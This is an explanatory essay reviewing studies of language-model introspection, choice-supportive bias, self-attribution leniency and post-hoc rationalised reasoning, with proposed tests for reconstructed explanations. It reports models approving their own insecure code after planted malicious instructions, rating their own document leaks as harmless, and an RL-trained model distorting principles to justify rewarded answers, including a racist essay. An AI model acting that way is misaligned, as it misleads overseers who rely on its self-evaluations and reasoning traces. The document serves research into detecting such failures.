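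Two large open-weight models also reported that a concept had been injected more often than they identified it correctly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those answers were "apple".

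Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone detects that something has happened and then makes up what it was. The model's wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words. If it could partly read the injected concept, those guesses should have been related to the concept. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection had by then pushed the model towards talking about the concept.

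The injections also made Qwen more likely to agree with other claims. At one setting, it agreed in 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the whole effect. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

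Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its internal activity directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had seemed to pass Lindsey's test, but they often classified these prompts as injected thoughts too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, so the original result did not replicate in every model.

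Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without representing their own internal states. A simple program that prints a warning whenever a number gets too high would also detect some interventions. This is a strong objection to calling the result introspection in a demanding sense, but it is weaker against the prefilled-word experiment, where the planted concept had to match the word and come before it.

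Whether a model can report an injection can also depend on how it is asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study raised a model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by including accurate information about introspection in the prompt. Without that information, the model's middle layers still contained signs of the injection, but these rarely reached its answers. Lederman and Mahowald found such signs in both of their models when the models denied an injection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism that other researchers found in Gemma 3 27B, in which features that respond to an injection switch off later features that produce a default "no".

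A model's failure to report an influence under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it cannot report it. Researchers need to try different questions and check that a more encouraging prompt doesn't simply produce more false alarms.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Injected concepts are an artificial test, and noticing one does not explain a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked whether models can report how much different considerations count in their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character cared about five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

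score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is how much of it the option has. Suppose only ceiling height and quiet matter, with weights of 50 and −30. A flat rated 0.9 for height and 0.2 for quiet scores 45 − 6 = 39. A flat rated 0.3 for height and 0.8 for quiet scores 15 − 24 = −9, so Macbeth chooses the first flat.

The training examples contained 50 choices for each character but never stated the weights. Afterwards, the researchers worked out the weights each model was really using from a new set of choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to report its weights without making a choice, so it could not infer them from its own answers. These are the correlations between the reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

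| Choices and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained characters, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained characters, after training on their choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained characters, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

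The first two rows are the best evidence of self-knowledge. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense about flats, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to them. After GPT-4o was trained on the choices, its reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its actual weights (0.54²).

For the third row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The reports then accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

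The results for new characters are harder to interpret. The researchers had not given these characters random weights, so the models chose according to what they already associated with someone like Jean Valjean. The models could have used the same general knowledge to produce a plausible report. Training may have improved their ability to express that knowledge as numbers, rather than their access to what drove the choice.

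Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Training that changed the weight a model gives an attribute may also have taught it to describe that weight, without it inspecting its own activity when it answers. Such a report would still be useful and about the model, but it would describe a general tendency. A model that correctly reports that it usually prefers high ceilings may still give the wrong reason for a particular choice if a hint or a label swayed that choice.

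GPT-4o's weights for the trained characters were already influencing its choices before it learned to report them more accurately. A model that fails to report an influence may therefore learn to report it with further training, so a claim that an influence is unconscious should specify the model, its training and the question it was asked.

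## Do models defend their own answers as people defend their self-esteem?

Self-protection is the last of the four ways in which hindsight bias and models' explanations might be alike. The best evidence for it in people comes from comparisons such as the stock-market game, in which the player who picked a stock called its extreme loss less foreseeable than an observer did. Both had the same information, so the difference must have come from who made the choice.

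Researchers can make the same comparison with a language model without assuming that it has feelings. They present an answer as the model's own, present the identical answer as someone else's, and measure the difference in treatment:

D = F(answer, own) − F(answer, someone else's)

F can be a rating, a confidence level or how often the model keeps the answer. If D is above zero, the model protects its own answers in this minimal sense. The answer has to be identical both times, because a model that prefers its own essay to a different one may have written the better essay.

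### Keeping an answer it can see

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. In a second message, they showed it a reply from another model, stated that model's accuracy as a figure between 50 and 100 per cent, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented this other model, and made it agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it or give no opinion.

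In the "shown" condition, the conversation still contained Gemma's first answer. In the "hidden" condition, the researchers replaced it with "xx", which removed Gemma's only record of it.

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5 per cent of cases when the first was hidden, but only 13.1 per cent when it was shown. When the answer was shown and the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed it. Showing Gemma the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigned to the option, adjusted to match how often it was right. The rise was unjustified, because the first answer contained no new information about the city.

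Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to view an option more favourably after choosing it. Kumaran and colleagues also found it in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which changed their first answer 15 to 25 percentage points less often when they were shown it.

They then tested three other explanations. Gemma might have been copying the visible answer without rereading the question, so they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed the wrong one as Gemma's first answer. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 8.8 per cent when it was right, which rules out simple copying. Alternatively, text in the conversation might outweigh knowledge in the weights. To test this, they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the information was in the conversation. Finally, they repeated the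 original task but told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. These are the shares of final answers that differed from the first:

| Task | First answer hidden (%) | First answer shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, Gemma's own answer | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Invented cities, Gemma's own answer | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Real cities, answer attributed to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

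In the last row, the bias disappears. This is the closest match to self-protection in the minimal sense, and it is the opposite of what would be rational. Gemma's first answer drew on the same information as its second, so showing Gemma that answer should have added nothing. Another model's answer could reflect information Gemma lacks, so it deserved at least a little weight.

But besides naming a different source, the new prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, whereas the original prompt had no information about the accuracy of Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have given the answer less weight partly because of this warning. A cleaner test would state the same accuracy for both sources.

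### Too much weight on criticism

Someone protecting their self-esteem should be reluctant to accept that they were wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave in to disagreement too easily. They compared each change in confidence with the one that Bayes' rule requires. If the model has confidence p in option B, and an adviser with accuracy a recommends option A, its new confidence in B should be:

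p′ = (1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)]

Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule requires. In this example, a fall of that size would take the model from 80 to about 37 per cent, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

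Gemma even deferred to an adviser that was right half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. When its first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77 per cent.

Showing Gemma its first answer lowered its rate of switching after opposing advice from 85.0 to 39.2 per cent. For GPT-4o, the rate fell only from 87.9 to 83.8 per cent. When the adviser gave no opinion, however, showing GPT-4o its answer lowered its rate of switching from 35.2 to 0.7 per cent. GPT-4o therefore almost always kept an answer it was shown if the adviser gave no opinion, but usually gave it up if the adviser disagreed. A person defending their self-esteem would have most reason to keep their answer when someone disagreed with it.

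Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. They doubt that a general tendency to please fully explains their behaviour, because it should also make models overreact to agreement. They propose two separate mechanisms, one that favours a visible answer and one that overweights contradiction.

### Leniency towards its own actions

A model that writes software may also have to check it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate how correct or risky an action was. They presented the same action either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier turn, as something it had just done.

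The models generally rated an action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's message. In one test, models had written insecure code after following malicious instructions planted in the files. A model was five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak was in the user's message, but 0 when it was in its own turn. Large shifts towards a harsher rating were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards a more lenient one.

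The leniency mostly benefited bad work. When the code was in the user's message, the ratings separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The effect depended on where the code appeared and was strongest when the model had actually written it. When ten models rated essays they had not written, placing the essays in the model's own turn made the average rating more lenient for three models and harsher for seven.

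This may not conflict with Gemma's results, where a statement about authorship removed the whole effect, because the two teams used labels differently. Khullar and colleagues added "you wrote this" to text in the user's message. Kumaran and colleagues changed only the wording of the second message, so the answer they attributed to another model was probably still in Gemma's own turn. A label may be enough to make a model treat its own answer as another's, but not enough to make it treat outside text as its own. Testing this would require running the same models on all four combinations of position and label.

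### Essays written by choice

People can stay consistent with what they have said or done by defending it or by changing their opinions to fit it. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns of the dangers and, instead of quitting, finds fault with the evidence or recalls a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90. Psychologists call the tension between the belief and the behaviour cognitive dissonance. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view and then often move towards the position they argued for. This happens mainly when they think they chose to write the essay, since people who were ordered to write it can explain it by the order.

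Banaji and her colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had it write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution in statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin on four questions and to base its answers on its broad knowledge instead of the essay. In half of the 900 conversations, they ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

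| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was told which essay to write and 2.32, about a third larger, when it had a nominal choice. Adjusting for Claude 3.5's ratings of essay quality, in case the essays in the choice condition were more persuasive, barely changed the result. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also found that models favoured their choices more when the prompt put them in control, although the bias varied greatly with the prompt's wording.

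Three quarters of the gap appeared without a choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from what they call a context window effect, in which positive text earlier in a conversation makes later text more positive. They argue that such an effect should not depend on choice, and that the remaining quarter therefore suggests "an analog form of humanlike cognitive selfhood".

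Cummins and colleagues dispute this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They repeated the first of Lehr's experiments, but sometimes supplied the essay themselves in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position whoever had written it. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offer new data against the criticism.

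The experiment by Cummins and colleagues is strong evidence that an essay can influence GPT-4o even if GPT-4o didn't write it. But the experiment they repeated did not compare giving the model a choice with giving it orders, so it does not explain the extra third.

### Imitation of human text

Language models learn from text in which people stand by their decisions and talk themselves into liking what they chose. They may reproduce this pattern the way they reproduce grammar. Lehr and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call "emergent mimicry". It accounts for the effect of choice, because choice also matters in the human behaviour the model would be copying.

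The name in the prompt can also determine which "self" a model favours. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned positive and negative words to the names of models, and each strongly favoured its own name. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini instead. In three of four repetitions, it gave Gemini every positive word and GPT every negative one. If the preference protected something lasting in the model, a line of text should not have shifted it to a competitor.

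Imitation may separate models from people less sharply than it seems to. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains human motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants) as a kind of pattern completion. In its example, someone sees data that challenge their political identity, and an unspoken norm of their group steers each step of their thinking until they "discover" a flaw in the unwelcome result.

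If imitation is the cause, a model trained on text without examples of people justifying their choices should show much less of the bias. Neither of the other accounts predicts this. Training such a model would be expensive, so a cheaper test is to disguise a famous experiment and see whether the effect weakens. But an unfamiliar task may also be harder. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests models on classic psychology experiments, a Llama model working alone had an error rate of up to 10 per cent on a substitute task with unfamiliar symbols, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors. The paper's comparison of how far the two models conform to a group therefore partly reflects their difference in ability.

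Existing results limit how much imitation can explain. GPT-4o's large shift after writing what it was told to write differs from the usual human result, and Gemma's bias was about as strong with invented cities as with real ones.

### Consistency with the conversation

A language model continues the text in front of it, and speakers in most texts don't contradict themselves from one line to the next. If an earlier turn contains "My answer is b", the same speaker is likely to give b as the final answer. Kumaran and colleagues add that the model may use a visible answer as a proxy for the evidence behind it, as if the answer must have had good grounds.

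This account has to be about consistency with what the same speaker has said, not just with the words in the text. If any mention of b made b more likely, Gemma's bias would not have disappeared when the same answer came from another model. Consistency with a speaker also explains why Khullar and colleagues found that the position of an action mattered more than a sentence about who wrote it, because a model's own turn marks what that speaker has said and done.

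An inference about the writer can also explain the effect of choice in the Putin experiment. The conversation includes the offer of a choice, and an essay that someone volunteers to write reveals more about their opinion than one they write to order. A model predicting what the essay's writer thinks of Putin should therefore give a more extreme rating after a free choice. Lehr and colleagues are right that a mere carry-over of positive words would not depend on choice, but this inference would.

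To tell consistency from self-protection, researchers could show a model a conversation in which another speaker answered b and then received advice, and ask it to predict that speaker's final answer. If consistency explains the model's stubbornness, it should predict that the speaker will keep b as often as it keeps its own answers. If it protects only its own answers, it should predict that the speaker will change more often. The existing control did not test this, because Gemma had to decide whether to change the other model's answer itself.

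### Reward in place of a motive

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to study motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B, a small model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

In one task, the model advised people whether to take a payoff now or a larger one later. For each question, it wrote 16 reasoning traces with answers. The researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring responses and away from the lowest-scoring ones, and repeated this for ten rounds. They rewarded one version for recommending the immediate payoff. After training, they gave that version a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that told it to favour the later payoff.

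As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and increasingly distorted its principles in the traces to support the trained answer. The same happened when the researchers reversed the two payoffs, when they rewarded either safe or risky options, and when they rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests. In one trace, that last model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so lead to action against racism.

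Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored how motivated the reasoning in each trace was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently scored 50 of the traces and was within one point of Gemini's score on 46. The prompt may have encouraged rationalisation, because in most tasks the model had to give its preferred answer before discussing the constitution. Motivated reasoning usually still increased without this step, but less smoothly.

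Reward acted like a motive here. It made one conclusion likely before the model had processed the case, and it reinforced whatever reasoning came before that conclusion, good or bad. When the prompt then required the opposite conclusion, the model's text had to discuss the principles and still end at the trained answer, and a slanted argument is the easiest way to connect the two. A person might build the same argument to protect their pride, but a strong tendency towards one conclusion is enough to produce it in the model.

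Howe and Carroll point out that such reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a trace can accurately record how a model reached its answer even when the reasoning was motivated throughout. Such reasoning can also be persuasive. They used the original Llama 3 8B to check whether answers obeyed the constitution. In a growing number of cases, it correctly reported a violation when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the trace. The larger Gemini model made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

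The researchers had rewarded the model for its conclusions, not for fooling anyone. If the reward had come from a judge as easily persuaded as the small Llama model, training would have directly favoured convincing excuses. Rationalization may be easier to detect from a model's internal activity than from its written reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that argued for a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Probes of the models' internal activity at the end of the trace detected this better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the whole trace.

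If reward for particular conclusions explains why a model defends an answer, the defence should grow during training and reverse when the reward reverses, as Howe and Carroll found. The model should also defend the rewarded conclusion when another model proposes it, and attack the opposite conclusion even when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier answer. If the cause is self-protection or consistency, the model should instead defend the answer presented as its own and attack the other model's. Howe and Carroll did not vary whose answer it was, so their experiment shows that reward can produce motivated reasoning but not that it produces loyalty to a model's own answers. Gemma's bias did depend on whose answer it was, so reward for particular conclusions probably did not cause it. Training that rewarded models for sounding consistent could still have strengthened the bias,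 and comparing Gemma before and after its training on human preferences would test this.

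## How can one test whether a particular explanation was reconstructed?

Suppose a language model estimates a 60 per cent chance that a new bridge will open on schedule, and gives the contractor's good record as its reason. The prompt also mentions that the user's colleague, an engineer, expects the bridge to open on time. After it does, someone asks the model what it would have said beforehand, and it answers 75 per cent.

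The model may have reached its forecast before it wrote any reasoning. Its stated reason could still be true, because the contractor's record may have determined the forecast. The stated reason is false if the colleague's opinion changed the estimate and the contractor's record did not, which could happen whether or not the bridge ever opens. Information about the outcome may also lead the model to misreport its earlier estimate. Only this misreport is a frame shift, and establishing it requires a record of the earlier estimate.

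People may describe any of these as an explanation made up afterwards, but evidence for one does little to show whether the others happened. A researcher can test for all of them by combining methods from earlier experiments. The numbers below for the bridge and similar questions are invented.

### Recording the answer first

The researcher first asks the question and saves the model's answer, confidence and stated reason before giving any feedback. Memory experiments with people, such as those Pohl and colleagues (2018) describe, also start by collecting an answer before any feedback.

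The saved answer is a foresight estimate only if the model did not learn the outcome in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* checks this by giving a model a company and a date, but no documents, and asking which way a figure moved. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the score is:

L = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means the model answers with a direction rather than "unknown". For Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.97, and spending had risen from 5.5 to 9.0 per cent of assets. A high score is a good reason to drop a question, although the model might only be guessing from a general trend. Li and colleagues found that leaked knowledge can shift a forecast without appearing in the model's output, so a low score is less informative.

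The researcher then reruns the unchanged prompt to see how much the answers vary by chance. When six models marked passages for *BAIT* in three identical runs, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, no model marked exactly the same passages every time in more than 9 of the 50 articles.

Without reruns, a researcher can mistake chance variation in a model's answers for the influence of a hint. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave two small models maths problems and repeated the ones they got wrong, this time with a hint at the right answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. A single rerun without the hint solved 59 per cent of these problems, so the hint may not have caused many of the switches. Problems that a model got wrong once will include many that it often gets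 right. Researchers should therefore use one set of runs to choose the questions and another to count the changed answers.

### Removing the suspected influence

The researcher then runs a blinded copy, which receives the same prompt without the colleague's opinion. Christian and Mazor point out that comparing the copy's decision with the original can reveal a bias in a single decision, which is impossible with a person. The researcher may also have to change words that hint at the missing information. Christian and Mazor, for example, replaced "he" and "she" with "they".

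Suppose the researcher has 100 yes-or-no questions like the one about the bridge, each with somebody's opinion in the prompt. Removing the opinion changes 30 answers, while rerunning the prompt with the opinion still in it changes 5. The opinions therefore account for about 25 changes, with a margin of error of roughly 10. Of the 30 explanations given for the answers that changed, 6 mention the opinion and 24 do not. Even if all 5 chance changes were among those 24, about 19 explanations would still have left out an opinion that affected the answer.

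These counts describe how the model usually behaves. To find out about the bridge, the researcher has to repeat that question many times. Suppose the model predicts an opening on time in 90 of 100 runs with the colleague's opinion and 60 of 100 without it. If the opinion never turns a "yes" into a "no", the share of "yes" answers that depended on it is:

(0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90 = 1/3

The opinion clearly influences the model, but there is only a one-in-three chance that it decided any particular "yes".

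An explanation that leaves out the opinion may still be partly true, so the researcher should also test the stated reason by giving the contractor a bad record. If the bad record doesn't change the forecast but removing the opinion does, the model probably gave a reason to fit an answer that the opinion produced.

### Disclosing an outcome

To test for a frame shift, the researcher hides the earlier reply and asks what the model would have estimated before the bridge opened. Some copies of the model first read that the bridge opened on time, others read that it opened late, and a control group reads nothing about the outcome. Hiding the reply removes both its text and the internal activity that the model computed from it, so each copy has to reconstruct the estimate.

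Because one of the two outcomes is false, a shift towards it can't come from the model remembering what really happened. The control group shows the effect of asking the question again. *The Reiteration Effect in Hindsight Bias* (Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1997) attributes some findings about hindsight to people believing an assertion more after it has been repeated. The control group also shows whether the backward-looking wording changes the answer, an effect Jhang could not separate from that of the outcome.

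| Question to the model | Average estimate, invented (%) |
|---|---|
| How likely is the bridge to open on time? | 60 |
| What would you have said? (no outcome given) | 62 |
| What would you have said? (told it opened on time) | 75 |

The net shift is the change after disclosure minus the change in the control group:

(75 − 60) − (62 − 60) = 13 points

The model's original answer of 60 cancels out, so the 13-point difference between the groups doesn't depend on it. But the original answer is needed to tell which group is wrong. If the model had originally said 75, the informed copies would be right and the control group would be 13 points too low.

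Each figure should be an average over many runs. If single answers typically vary by 10 points, a gap of 13 between two of them could easily be due to chance. With 25 runs for each question, the standard error of the gap between the averages is about 3 points, so a gap of 13 is hard to attribute to chance.

The researcher should also let the model answer that it can't tell. If it answers that it has no record but would guess 75 per cent, its reconstruction is biased, but it hasn't mistaken the guess for its earlier view. A full frame shift requires the model to present 75 per cent as the answer it gave or would have given.

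### Adding a probe and steering

When the model's weights are available, the researcher can train a probe on other questions and apply it to the activity just before the reasoning trace. If the probe predicts the forecast better than a classifier given only the prompt's text, that is the most direct evidence of a pre-committed answer. Steering along the probe's direction then tests whether that activity can change the forecast. Neither method shows that the contractor's record was a false reason, since the record may have influenced the activity the probe measures. They also don't reveal a frame shift, which is an error about the earlier estimate rather than about when the model formed it.

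### Explanations with the answer supplied

Before using any of these methods on an explanation that may or may not have been reconstructed, a researcher should test them on one that is known to have been. The simplest way to produce one is to give a model both a question and its answer and ask for reasoning that connects them. The researcher can then compare this with the same model's reasoning about the question when it hasn't seen the answer. A method that can't distinguish the two is unlikely to detect a subtler case.

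Developers deliberately have models write reasoning for answers they are given, because many questions have good answers but few have written reasoning. They then train another model on this reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such reasoning depends on the supplied answer. Too much dependence is a problem because the newly trained model will have to reason without seeing an answer.

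Their simplest measure is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It ignores words from the question and gives rare words more weight. A second measure takes the finished reasoning and compares how uncertain a model is about the next token with and without the answer in its prompt:

T = average of [H(without answer) − H(with answer)]

H is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become likely. If two tokens are equally likely without the answer, H is 1 bit. If the answer makes one of them certain, H falls to 0, and that point in the text contributes 1 bit to the average. A high T means the answer makes the reasoning much easier to predict.

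The last measure works in the other direction and shows how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer:

P = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

S₀ measures how hard the answer is for a model to predict from the question alone, as the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. S₁ is the same measure when the model is also given the reasoning. P is the fractional drop from S₀ to S₁, so a drop from 2 bits to 1.5 gives a P of 0.25. Sound reasoning should also make the answer easier to predict, so P means little unless it is compared with the P of reasoning written without the answer.

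Peng and colleagues applied the measures to reasoning by Qwen3-4B about questions that people had asked chatbots. They rescaled the scores so that 0 corresponds to reasoning written without the answer and 50 to the middle of the methods they compared:

| Instruction to the model | Shared words | Answer's effect on the next token (T) | Reasoning's effect on the answer (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
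| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap between its reasoning and the answer, but increased the answer's effect on the next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, since the model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They did not test this explanation directly, and with the larger Qwen3-8B the increase was only from 49.6 to 50.8. It is safer to conclude only that the instruction did not make the reasoning less dependent on the answer.

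Their remedy is the outline in the last row. The model first writes a series of steps, each with a label such as "planning" or "inference" and a description that leaves out specific values, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". It then expands the outline into full reasoning. The outline reduces the model's dependence on the answer, which stays in the prompt throughout.

Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning that a larger model wrote using each method. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on the ordinary version, 51.5 with the instruction to hide the answer and 56.3 with outlines. Training the larger model to write better outlines raised the score to 59.5. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 before any of this training and 33.3, 35.0, 40.0 and 44.2 afterwards, in the same order.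 Outlines therefore helped, but even the best version left the model much worse at competition mathematics. The training questions included little comparable mathematics, so dependence on the answer may not explain the whole loss.

Known cases also show how often a detector misses. Qwen3-4B had the answer in context when it wrote the ordinary reasoning, yet 38 per cent of those texts scored below 50 on both T and P, so a detector with that cutoff would miss them. Some may not be real misses, because a model can solve an easy problem itself even with the answer in context.

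A detector that works on explanations a model was asked to write may fail on spontaneous ones. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to distinguish real solutions to maths problems from justifications that a model wrote for a supplied answer, and the probes succeeded in all seven models tested. In the two models where the researchers could check, however, these probes did not reliably detect explanations that human annotators had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on answers that changed after a hint sometimes did, depending on the model and the type of question. A researcher who suspects that a hint influenced an answer should therefore include hinted answers among the known cases.

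### Why wording is weak evidence

Phrases that sound like hindsight don't show what a writer thought earlier. The instructions for annotators in *BAIT* list "it was always clear that", "anyone could have seen this coming" and "they should have known", along with the selective mention of early warnings. These show how a text may affect its readers, which is what the benchmark measures. A frame shift can occur without any of them. For example, "I would have said about 75 per cent" sounds careful but may be 15 points too high. A forecaster who put 95 per cent on record, however, can truthfully say that the outcome looked clear.

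Even for that purpose, hindsight bias is hard to locate in a text. Two trained annotators agreed fairly well on which of 50 news articles contained it, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), the highest for any of the nine biases. But of the nine, they agreed least on which words expressed it, with an overlap score of 0.33 out of 1. Given ten annotated examples, six leading models found hindsight bias in an average of 7.5 articles, compared with 11 in the final human labels. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in only 1.7.

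Statistical patterns in a text can mislead too. Peng and colleagues dropped an earlier measure based on how a model's uncertainty rises and falls during reasoning. Its scores correlated strongly with length (rank correlation 0.72). It also never compared the text with and without the answer in view, so short, smooth reasoning could get a low score while still depending on the answer.

### False alarms and misses

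A common test removes steps from a reasoning trace and checks whether the answer changes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful, describes an unchanged answer as a sign of possible unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues compared this test with the human labels on 633 traces from two small models. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the traces and judge them. These are the AUROC scores for detecting unfaithful traces, where 0.5 is chance:

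| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Scores well below 0.5 mean that the removal test tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones. When the answer was right, removing a step changed its probability by an average of 0.230 in faithful traces and 0.405 in unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, whereas a justification built around an answer is more easily disrupted by the removal.

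Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful would have scored 0.696. In the full collection, annotators labelled 45 per cent of traces with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14 per cent of those with right answers. They could probably see whether the answer was right, which may have influenced their labels. A detector can therefore seem to find unfaithful traces when it is mostly finding wrong answers.

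Other methods have their own weaknesses:

| Method | Possible cause of a false alarm | Possible cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a cue | The edit also changes the meaning of the question | Another cue is enough to produce the same answer |
| Checking whether the reason mentions the cue | The cue worked through the reason given | The model mentions the cue but understates its effect |
| Disclosing an outcome | The model gives its current view instead of its earlier one | Shifts towards and away from the outcome cancel out |
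| Reading the answer with a probe | The probe detects the topic of the question | The activity contains the answer in a form too complex for the probe |
| Asking another model to judge | Clumsy but honest reasoning looks suspicious | Fluent reasoning hides the influence |

Zaman and Srivastava found that traces omitting a hint still helped produce the hinted answer, which is evidence of the false alarm in the second row.

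Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. For wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, Angdembay and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judge's scores and a probe's, and using both worked modestly better than using the judge alone. This result comes from 144 traces by one model.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if reconstructed explanations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are reconstructed, and a detector flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 80 reconstructed explanations and 90 others, so fewer than half of its alarms will be correct. The researcher should therefore rerun the question with and without the suspected cue before concluding anything about a flagged explanation.
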